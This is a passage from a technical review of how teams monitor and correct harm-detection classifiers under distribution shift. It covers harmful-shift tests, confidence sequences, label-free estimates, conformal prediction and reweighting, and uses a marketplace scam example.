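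In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested a method that needs no access to the classifier's internals. They gave a separate model the message and the classifier's verdict, and had it predict whether the verdict was correct. This version is for a service where software may read customers' messages but staff may not. For services where even software may not read the text, they also tested a version that receives only a "fingerprint", a simplified and deliberately noisy form of the embedding.

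They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks on chatbots and ordinary prompts. Each dataset in turn served as the unfamiliar traffic, and the separate model learned from labelled examples in the other twelve. The table shows how often this model correctly predicted whether a verdict was right, compared with trusting every verdict.

| Classifier | Trusting every verdict | GPT-5.4 with ten examples, best version | Small network, embeddings | Small network, fingerprints |
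|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 71% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 70% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 gave the largest gains, but they varied a lot between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the version in the table helped on only six of the 13 datasets. The fingerprints added little and made Qwen3Guard's result slightly worse.

The probability estimates were poor on unfamiliar data. Even the best-calibrated model was off by about 21 percentage points on average, excluding GPT-5.4, from which Faulkner and colleagues could not get probabilities. The models were better at ranking verdicts from most to least doubtful. With the best rankings, a service could automatically accept between 24% and 36% of all verdicts while keeping errors to at most 10% of those it accepted. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which verdicts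 need another look, not for estimating a classifier's overall accuracy.

With only two labels, judging whether a verdict is correct amounts to classifying the message again. If the separate model marks a "harmless" verdict as wrong, it is classifying the message as harmful. Part of the gain probably comes from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than the ones it was checking. Reclassifying the message also makes the separate model depend on the rules behind its own training labels, as the first model does.

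### Why a rule change can leave no trace

Two hypothetical marketplaces receive exactly the same messages. One keeps its old rules, and the other adopts the new rules from the earlier example, which ban requests to move to another app but let sellers give a phone number for furniture collection. The classifier's embeddings, hidden states and scores are identical in both marketplaces, but its error rate is zero in the first and 15% in the second.

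A label-free detector uses only the inputs x and quantities computed from them. If P(x) is the same in both marketplaces, the detector is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate under the old rules therefore has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm under the new ones. More unlabelled messages, a better classifier or a different measure of distance wouldn't help. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if something else already fixes P(y | x), the chance of each label for a given input.

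When concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, a model cannot be adapted to it without labelled data from the new conditions, according to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018). Many papers call a change in P(x) "virtual drift" and a change in P(y | x) "real drift", terms that *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains.

Solozobov illustrates the problem with 590,540 online card payments. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data, then altered the data from the following five months in different ways and ran three kinds of label-free monitor, which tracked the model's scores, its inputs and its uncertainty. The last column gives the model's F1.

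| Change to the data | Months in which the monitors reacted | F1 in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.142 |
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and some labels reversed | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Fraud relabelled as genuine, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The monitors flagged the noise every month, although it did little damage, but never flagged the relabelling, which made the model almost useless. They were certain to miss the relabelling because they had no access to the labels. The model was also weak to begin with, and part of the fall in F1 came from fraud becoming rarer. The experiment is still a useful warning against treating a dashboard with no alerts as proof that a check is working.

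A rule change may show up in the data later, once users adapt to it. If the classifier reads the policy text, its scores may also jump as soon as the team edits that text. An alarm would then show that the edit changed the scores, but not that the new verdicts were right. News can also change the correct labels without any visible change in the data, as when officials declare the winner of an election.

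### Assumptions that restore an answer

A team can estimate errors from unlabelled data if it makes the right assumption about what stayed the same. Under covariate shift, it can reweight its old test results to match the new mix of inputs. Under label shift, it can estimate the new class shares, as Alibaba did, and reweight by class. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can give different error rates for the same data.

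For example, suppose the marketplace's classifier normally flags 2.93% of messages, and one day it flags 4.79%. If that is all the team knows, the two assumptions lead to these estimates for a million messages:

| Assumption | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the classifier's two error rates are unchanged | 1,500 | 19,400 | 0.15% |
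| Covariate shift: flagged and unflagged messages are each as likely to be harmful as before | 490 | 32,400 | 0.05% |

The marketplace's limit is 0.1%, so it fails under one assumption and passes under the other. It can't tell from the unlabelled data which assumption is right.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes a less strict assumption, allowing the labels and a few input features to change together. But newer methods still restrict what can change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for instance, assumes that the inputs within each class stay the same. RCV's error estimates require the probes to stay calibrated on current traffic, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that a shift can prevent this.

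Sales and news events can break all of the common assumptions.

| Assumption | How a sale can break it | How news or a new rule can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The same input keeps the same label | Scammers copy the wording of genuine discount offers | New facts or rules change the correct verdict on the same message |
| Each class looks the same | Honest customers ask about late parcels and discount codes | People who condemn an attack use the same words as people who praise it |
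| Probabilities stay calibrated | Harm becomes rarer, so old scores are too high | The classifier still predicts labels under the old rule |

Reweighting under covariate shift also requires the reference data to include every kind of input that now appears. If a sale introduces a type of message that nobody sent before, there are no old test results for it to reweight.

A company already knows when it changes its own rules, but it needs labels to measure the effect. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes detectors that need labels for only part of the data. Even a small random sample can reveal a large change. If a new rule makes 15% of verdicts wrong, a random sample of 30 labelled messages has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. If it makes 1% wrong, the team needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance.

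## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A drift detector raises an alarm when the data change, and during a sale they always do. The marketplace's team needs to know whether its check has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm by that effect alone. They start with a loss, a number for the cost of each decision, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk R is the expected loss per item. A shift is harmful if

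R_now > R_ref + ε,

where R_ref is the risk under the conditions of the original test and ε is a tolerance that the team sets in advance. Every other shift is harmless, however different the data look. The marketplace's harm rate was 0.05% on a normal day and its limit is 0.1%, so a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points would make the definition match its promise. The tolerance can also be relative, such as a 50% increase in risk.

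### Two test cases

Suppose a sale doubles traffic to two million messages, half of them about the sale. Scammers also send twice as many messages, and the classifier's error rates stay the same. A detector that compares embeddings would soon raise an alarm, but the shift counts as harmless because harmful messages that reach users are still 0.05% of traffic. The number of those messages still rises from 500 to 1,000, so a team that cares about the number of victims needs a separate limit on how many get through each day.

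Now suppose traffic stays at a million messages, but 526 of the 10,000 scams use a new script that the classifier always misses. It still misses 5% of the other 9,474, or about 474, so the number of missed scams doubles from 500 to 1,000. Only about one message in 1,900 has changed, far too few for most input monitors to detect.

Whether this shift counts as harmful depends on the loss:

| What the loss counts | Risk before | Risk after |
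|---|---|---|
| Every error equally, over all messages | 2.03% | 2.08% |
| Missed scams, over all messages | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Missed scams, over scams only | 5% | 10% |

With the first loss and a tolerance of one percentage point, the team would call it harmless if missed scams doubled. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow a different weight for each kind of mistake. If a wrongly flagged message counts a hundredth as much as a missed scam, the risk rises by 72%.

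The definition also ignores whether retraining would help, so the covariate shift that Oda called harmless could count as harmful.

### Why repeated testing misleads

A team can only estimate the risk from a sample, and every test has some chance of a false alarm. If the team runs one independent test a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days without a change is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over 100 days it is 99.4%.

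Testing all the data collected so far makes the tests overlap, which slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error level. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recalculated it as each item arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

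The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error among the tests. For 30 tests at an overall level of 5%, each gets 0.17%. A team that plans to monitor indefinitely has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests, for example by halving the share each time, which leaves almost nothing for the thirtieth test. In the simulation, bounds that used this halving rule did not tighten as more data arrived.

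### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each sample size, with the property that

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the true value and α is the allowed error. An ordinary confidence interval promises this only for a single sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, a team can look after every label and stop whenever it likes.

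One way to build such a sequence is with imaginary bets. Suppose someone claims that the error rate is at most 5%. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each labelled item at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%. For instance, the gambler's money triples after each error and shrinks by 10.5% after each correct verdict. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The team can reject the claim as soon as the gambler reaches £20. If the error rate is 15%, reaching £20 takes about 50 items on average. The confidence sequence contains the error rates that such bets have not yet ruled out.

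The price is a wider interval. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a formula for measurements with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1. After t measurements, the interval is the average plus or minus

1.7 √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t].

For α = 5% and 1,000 measurements, this is ±0.13, compared with ±0.06 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's precision would take more than four times as much data.

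### The test, step by step

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a test for harmful shifts:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed maximum, a tolerance ε and an allowed chance of a false alarm, δ. Split δ into two parts, one for the reference data and one for current data.
2. From a labelled reference sample, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original risk. An ordinary bound is enough because the team calculates it only once.
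3. As labels arrive, singly or in batches, update a lower bound Lₜ on the current risk, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the shift is harmless, a false alarm can happen only if U is too low or Lₜ is too high at some point. The chance that either ever happens is at most δ. This guarantee holds for any type of shift, as long as the items are independent. If conditions keep changing, the guarantee applies to the average risk since monitoring began.

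A small reference sample makes the test less sensitive. In one simulation, 1,000 reference items put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate would have to rise by about 7.5 points before the test could reliably raise an alarm. The choice of bound matters even more when harm is rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound based only on the sample size, would need about 30 million labels to bring U within 0.025 points of the marketplace's 0.05% harm rate. A bound that accounts for the low variance would need tens of thousands.

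In an experiment on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images and then fed it altered ones. They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points and ran the test 50 times for each alteration. Moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though people would probably find that the mildest change, while blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them was not. In a second experiment, on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently caused harm.

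They also found that an older method, which looks for any departure from stable data, behaved much the same during slow harmless and slow harmful drifts. It missed a harmful shift that was present from the first item, because the data looked stable.

### A late change takes longer to find

Like DDM, the test tracks an average, so it reacts more slowly to a sudden failure after a long good record. Suppose the marketplace has labelled 10,000 scams with a miss rate of 5%, and it tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points. If the miss rate jumps to 15%, the average passes 7% only after another 2,500 labelled scams, even with no sampling error.

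For a scheduled sale, the simplest solution is to start a new test when the sale begins. Each new test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the team still has to account for how many sales it runs.

When the date of a shift is unknown, Shekhar and Ramdas build a second confidence sequence backwards from the newest item and raise an alarm when it no longer overlaps with the forward one. The delay does not keep growing with the length of the good record. In exchange, the method no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average number of items before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 1.5, or about 500 for α = 0.1%. It can also be slow. In one simulated run, the average rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 items, and the alarm came 464 items later.

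### Testing without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace true errors with estimates. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. On separate labelled data, they choose a cutoff above which at least 80% of the items actually have high errors. Once the model is in use, they count the items above the cutoff, subtract the share of mistaken selections found in the labelled data, and apply a confidence sequence to the result.

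Their false-alarm guarantee assumes that low-error items wrongly selected by the second model do not become more common, which nobody can check without labels. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments. The assumption does not ensure detection, and the test would still miss a new scam script that both models rate as easy.

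In tests on four datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the cutoff still picked out 40% to 90% of the high-error items. Results were weaker on US census data, where the first model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each state's 2014 data and applied it to the other states and to later years. Their test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 1% of the harmful shifts when it was simply given the estimated errors.

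### Combining a few true labels with many model-made ones

A team that can label a few items during an event has a safer option. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a model to label a large sample, then correct the result with a small sample of true labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

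risk = (risk on the large sample, using model-made labels) + (risk on the small sample, using true labels) − (risk on the small sample, using model-made labels).

For example, a language model labels 15,000 messages, and the classifier's error rate is 4.0% when measured against those labels. On 1,000 other messages, the error rate is 3.0% against the moderators' labels and 3.6% against the model's. The model's labels overstate the error rate by 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.4%.

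This estimate is right on average, however bad the labelling model is. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier, and the method can rely less on the model's labels if past data show that they are not helping. The estimates then go into the same kind of test as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with the same limit on false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled items at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average risk passed the limit at step 280. The method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, the best labelling model they tried, it raised the alarm at about step 450. These gains are useful but modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety team.

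A sale could break the guarantee of each method in a different way.

| Method | Labels needed during the sale | What could break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | A random sample | Errors are not independent when a scammer reuses one script |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Honest messages with unfamiliar discount codes look like likely errors |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few at every step | True labels come only from customers who complain |

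### False alarms over 30 days

Many teams monitor only their inputs, with a fixed alarm level. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of such monitoring on census records with 14 features, such as age. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five repetitions. The last detector listed trains a classifier to tell current data from reference data.

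| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With small batches, the usual PSI limit was useless. But a detector with few false alarms could still miss drift. When Singh gradually increased people's ages by up to 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days during the drift and MMD on none. Singh did not measure whether the older ages made any model less accurate, so these figures show how sensitive the tests were to the change but not whether they can detect harm.

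Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but caused more real changes to be missed. The paper's tables do not support this. They show identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction, and no detection rates with it. The software may already have applied a correction in the standard runs. That would also explain why KS had so few false alarms, since 14 independent tests at a 5% level would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days.

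It is easy to calculate how much correcting for multiple tests lowers the chance of detecting a real change. Suppose a single test at the 5% level would detect a change in one feature 80% of the time, and the test statistic is roughly normal.

| Tests the team corrects for | Chance of detecting the change | Data needed to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Same as before |
| 14 (one day) | 46% | 1.8 times as much |
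| 420 (30 days) | 15% | 2.8 times as much |

Without a correction, staff may stop paying attention to alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If harmful shifts occur on three days a year, and a detector catches all three but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days, only about one alarm in seven is real. Varied traffic can make this worse, as Leong found when mixing harmless prompts from several sources.

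### Using knowledge of the event

People often know why the data changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that use information from outside the model, such as holiday calendars, marketing plans and records of software changes. In its example, an online shop predicts which customers will leave, and an alarm goes off when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The team cannot identify the cause from the visit counts alone. A campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have drawn younger users away, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case engineers need to repair them.

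A monitor can use a calendar to ignore certain alarms on sale days, compare a sale with earlier sales, or apply a separate alarm range during the event. It can also attach the event to the alarm and leave the decision to a person. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers often write such rules based on their own judgement and record them only in chat messages or personal notes.

There is little evidence that this works. Leest and colleagues cite only one study for suppressing alarms about known harmless shifts, and they say nobody has yet evaluated or compared the patterns they describe.

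### When suppression hides a real failure

In another invented case from their survey, the same shop's model starts sending 22% more discount offers because customers seem less active. The team checks the calendar, finds no public holiday and keeps looking. They trace the change to a software update that left the old field for visit length blank in about 35% of records. If there had been a holiday that week, the team could easily have blamed it and left the fault in place.

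Failures may also be more likely during events, since companies release new software for a sale and attackers can hide in the extra traffic. Suppose a shop has ten sale days a year, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, and the chance is 0.5% on each of the remaining days. Turning off alarms on sale days would affect fewer than 3% of days but hide over a third of the expected failures.

One response is to suppress only alarms about inputs, such as a surge in questions about parcels, and leave on alarms about errors, including tests for harmful shifts. This is the best protection where labels arrive in time, but a random sample from a one-day sale may contain too few scams to reveal a rise in the miss rate. Raising the error tolerance for the sale would bring back the original problem. If the team allows two extra percentage points of error because sales are always difficult, it will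 also ignore a software fault that adds two points.

The team can also compare the sale with earlier sales instead of turning the alarm off. A failure that makes this sale unlike the others would still stand out. But a shop may have only a few past sales, and if last year's included a fault that nobody noticed, the monitor will treat the same fault as normal.

Narrow rules for suppressing expected alarms also help. A sale explains more messages about discount codes, but it does not explain blank fields, a change on only one server, or unusual traffic a week after the sale ends. Each rule should name the signal, the expected direction and size of the change, and an end time. Alarms that fit a rule can go to a list that someone reads the same day, along with a small random sample of messages. Reviewing them takes staff time on the busiest day of the year, and this process can still miss a new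 scam that leaves the monitored signals within their expected range.

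## Correcting a check after a shift

Once a team knows that a shift is harmful, it has several possible responses, which differ mainly in what they assume about the shift.

| Response | What it assumes | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the scores | Only the class shares changed | Minutes, given the new shares | A bad estimate moves scores the wrong way |
| Move the threshold | Scores still rank messages well | Minutes | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
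| Reweight old labelled data | Old data include every current kind of message, and the labels still hold | Hours | A few old messages carry most of the weight |
| Retrain | Enough correct new labels | Usually days | The model gets worse on ordinary traffic |
| Send doubtful cases to people | Reviewers know the current rules and have time | Immediate if staff are on duty | The queue overflows |
| Restrict or stop the model | Users can manage without it | Minutes | Honest users lose the service |

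The first three responses reuse what the team learned before the shift, so they cannot repair a check after a rule change unless someone relabels the old data. People can apply a new rule at once, but the marketplace's reviewers can read only 30,000 messages a day. If 5% of the five million messages on the sale day were doubtful, reading them would take more than eight days.

A restriction needs no labels. For example, the marketplace could block links from accounts less than a week old during the sale. This would help only if scammers mostly use new accounts, and it would annoy honest new sellers. Switching off the check, as the Michigan hospital did with its sepsis alert, is riskier than switching off the model it monitors.

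### Rescaling the scores

When only the class shares change, a short formula corrects the scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that message x is harmful are

odds before = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the old share of harmful messages. Under label shift, the first factor stays the same. If the new share is π′, then

odds after = odds before × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

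For a calibrated score s, this gives a corrected score of

s′ = s(π′/π) / [s(π′/π) + (1 − s)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

On the marketplace's sale day, the harmful share falls from 1% to 0.2%, which multiplies the odds of harm by 0.198. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which fall to 0.198, or a probability of about 0.17. A score of 0.95 falls to 0.79.

The correction never changes how messages rank by score, so blocking every message with a corrected score above 0.5 has the same effect as keeping the old scores and raising the threshold to 0.83. Correcting the scores is more convenient when several systems use the same score with different thresholds, such as one that blocks messages and another that suspends accounts.

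The scores must already be calibrated, and neural networks' scores often aren't. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that a popular fix, which adjusts all of a model's confidence by a single number, left the model's average predictions biased towards some classes. When the researchers also corrected this bias, rescaling beat two methods that retrain the model with new class weights. They also recommend setting π to the average calibrated score on old data instead of the share of harmful labels. Otherwise, if 1% of old messages were harmful but the scores averaged 1.5%, a day without any shift would look like a rise in harm.

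The estimate of the new harmful share also has to be roughly right. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), correcting with estimated shares worked almost as well as with the true ones. But if questions about late parcels raise the marketplace's false positive rate to 3%, the usual estimate of the harmful share would be about 1.3%. The correction would then raise a score of 0.50 to 0.56, even though harm had become rarer.

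Errors like this matter most near the threshold. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) gives the example of a protective measure that costs a tenth of the damage it prevents, so it is worth taking when the chance of damage exceeds 10%. If the forecast is 15% but the true chance is 5%, taking the measure roughly doubles the expected avoidable cost.

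Under concept shift, the formula is wrong even if the team knows the new share exactly, because it assumes that p(x | harmful) stays fixed. In the earlier example with 100 messages, the new rules banned requests to move to another app and allowed phone numbers for furniture collection, which moved whole types of message from one class to the other. The banned share rose from 20% to 25%, so the formula would multiply every message's odds by 1.33. A request to move to another app that used to score 0.02 would now score 0.03, when it should be close to 1. A permitted phone number that used to score 0.98 would score slightly higher, when it should be close to 0.

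### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return more than one label when it is unsure. The team chooses a target coverage, such as 90%, which is how often the set of labels should include the correct one. A simple version for a harm classifier works like this:

1. Take n labelled messages that were not in the training data. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
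2. Sort these numbers and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed miss rate. With 999 messages and a target of 90%, this is the 900th smallest. It becomes the cutoff.
3. For a new message, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. A message with a 90% chance of harm gets only the label "harmful", so the system blocks it. A message with a 60% chance gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. With a low cutoff, some messages get no label, and these can go to a reviewer too.

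The target holds on average however bad the classifier is, if the old and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A bad classifier just produces more sets with both labels. But on a normal day, 99% of the marketplace's messages are harmless, so labelling every message harmless would give 99% coverage while missing every harmful one. A team that worries about missed scams can calculate a separate cutoff from harmful messages.

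A sale breaks exchangeability. For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each old example by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the old distribution of inputs and q is the new one. The cutoff becomes a weighted quantile, which also takes account of the new message's own weight.

One test of weighting used 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. After an artificial shift, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights over 5,000 repetitions. In practice, a team has to estimate the weights from unlabelled data. *KMM-CP* (2026), a newer method for estimating them, still relies on the usual covariate-shift assumptions.

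Weighting also makes the labelled data less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 labelled messages, 100 of them about late parcels, and a sale raises that topic's share from 10% to 50%. To match the new mix, each parcel message gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56. The weighted sample then gives estimates only about as precise as 360 unweighted messages from the new mix would.

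### Adjusting the cutoff as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the type of shift. After each labelled item, they adjust the miss rate that they use to set the cutoff:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes later sets larger. With a target miss rate of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a correct set raises it by 0.0005.

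They prove that after T items, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With these settings and a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T. After 18,100 labels, the average must be within one percentage point of the target. With 200 labels or fewer, the limit is too loose to rule out that every set was wrong. At 20 labels an hour, the marketplace would need about ten hours to collect more than that.

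The method can help before the formula gives a useful guarantee, but it takes time. If a sale raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%, αₜ at first falls by an average of 0.001 per label. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 would take at least 50 labels, or two and a half hours. A larger step size would be faster but would make the sets fluctuate more.

Coverage can be right on average over the long run and still be poor on a given day. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on share prices, their method kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis for one badly hit company, while a fixed setting failed. But they measured coverage over about two years at a time, so the tests show little about the first days of a crisis. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), derives bounds for shorter periods without several unrealistic assumptions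 that the earlier short-term result needed.

Late labels slow the method further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of five steps splits the updates into five separate sequences, so the setting at step 6 depends on the result at step 1 but not on steps 2 to 5. Each sequence learns from only a fifth of the labels. They also argue that the effect of a delay depends on the ratio of its length to the time past errors stay informative. In simulations, this ratio explained performance well for one kind of data but less well for two others. By that measure, a three-day delay is very long for a one-day sale.

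In the first hours after an abrupt shift, ordinary conformal prediction has lost its guarantee, and the online version guarantees almost nothing yet. The weighted version can work immediately, but only if the team already has good weights and the shift is a covariate shift.

### When weighting fails silently

Leong tried weighting on the same four safety classifiers from the detection tests, with 300 calibration prompts and a 90% target. After an alarm, Leong estimated the weights by comparing the embeddings of old and new prompts with a simple model (logistic regression), and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

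For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, the weights made little difference. The embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the simple model could separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. It classed every old prompt as completely unlike the new traffic and gave it the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have much the same effect as no weights, and coverage rose by at most 10 percentage points on any of the three shifts tested.

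Only DeBERTa benefited much from the correction, and only on some shifts. Its coverage rose from 39.5% to 78.5% on reworded prompts but by just two percentage points on attack suffixes. No error message flagged the weak results, and the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. On the known jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128.

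To check whether the simple model was overfitting, Leong randomly split ordinary prompts into two groups, with no shift between them. Using Text-Moderation's embeddings, the model separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on new data. Leong did not run this check on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

There are other reasons to treat the coverage figures with caution. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones were labelled harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift. Leong also simplified the weighting, which removes the theoretical guarantee. The benefit of using 32 dimensions was measured on only one type of shift.

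More importantly, Leong did not record how often the sets contained both labels. A system that sent every message to a reviewer would have 100% coverage, so some of the improvement may have come from sending more messages to people. A marketplace would need to know both the coverage and the share of messages sent to reviewers before using the method in a sale.

### Retraining on selected examples

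*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) retrains a toxicity classifier when any of several monitors raises an alarm. The monitors track changes in the text, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts and the toxic comments it misses. Each update trains a small add-on to the model on 800 labelled comments. The target mix is 280 toxic comments with low scores, 200 attacks on identity groups that the model is likely to miss, 200 harmless comments with high scores and 120 uncertain cases.

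One test used later comments from the same source as the training data, and the other used a dataset of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The monitor for general changes in the text stayed below its alarm level in both tests, but other monitors raised alarms. The table compares the selected examples with 800 random ones, half of them toxic.

| Test | Update | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
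|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments | None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| | Random examples | 85.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% |
| | Selected examples | 87.8% | 6.1% | 83.3% |
| Different dataset | None | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55.7% |
| | Random examples | 81.7% | 7.9% | 58.6% |
| | Selected examples | 85.2% | 8.1% | 60.1% |

The comparison between selected and random examples is unreliable because something is wrong with the rows for random examples. On a single test set, a classifier that catches a larger share of the toxic comments must miss fewer of them, but here the selected examples lead to both a higher catch rate and more misses. In the first test, the figures for random examples imply that 33% of the comments were toxic, while the other two rows imply 50%.

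The improvement over no update is more believable, but some of it may have come from the new thresholds alone. Xin and colleagues used recent data to choose new thresholds for the updated models, while the old model kept its old threshold. On the different dataset, the figures imply that the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%.

The marketplace would struggle to find suitable training examples in time. About half the comments in these tests were toxic, but missed scams are so rare on the marketplace that finding 280 would take a lot of work.

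### Combining detection and correction

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a main monitor for how well the model's predictions fit the correct labels and a second monitor for the inputs. Both work like the gambler in the test for harmful shifts, whose winnings are evidence that something has changed. When the input monitor detects a change, the system starts reweighting the old data to match the new inputs. If the main monitor's winnings keep growing despite this correction, it raises an alarm.

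One example is a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model can adjust by reweighting its old data, which include many of them. If the patients are much older than before, reweighting can't help, and the main monitor raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if a new infection is especially severe in children, but in that case the input monitor doesn't, because the patients' ages haven't changed. The system treats an alarm from the main monitor alone as a sign of concept shift.

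In an experiment on medical spending, a harmless shift triggered an alarm from an ordinary monitor but not from WATCH. WATCH also kept coverage at its 90% target and gave narrower prediction intervals. On photographs, it adapted to mild and moderate changes in brightness and raised an alarm at the most severe level.

It also raised alarms sooner than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test when both had to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. On three datasets with concept shift, it needed an average of 116 to 190 items, compared with 537 to 803 for their test. With a looser limit on false alarms, the two were about equally fast on two of the three datasets.

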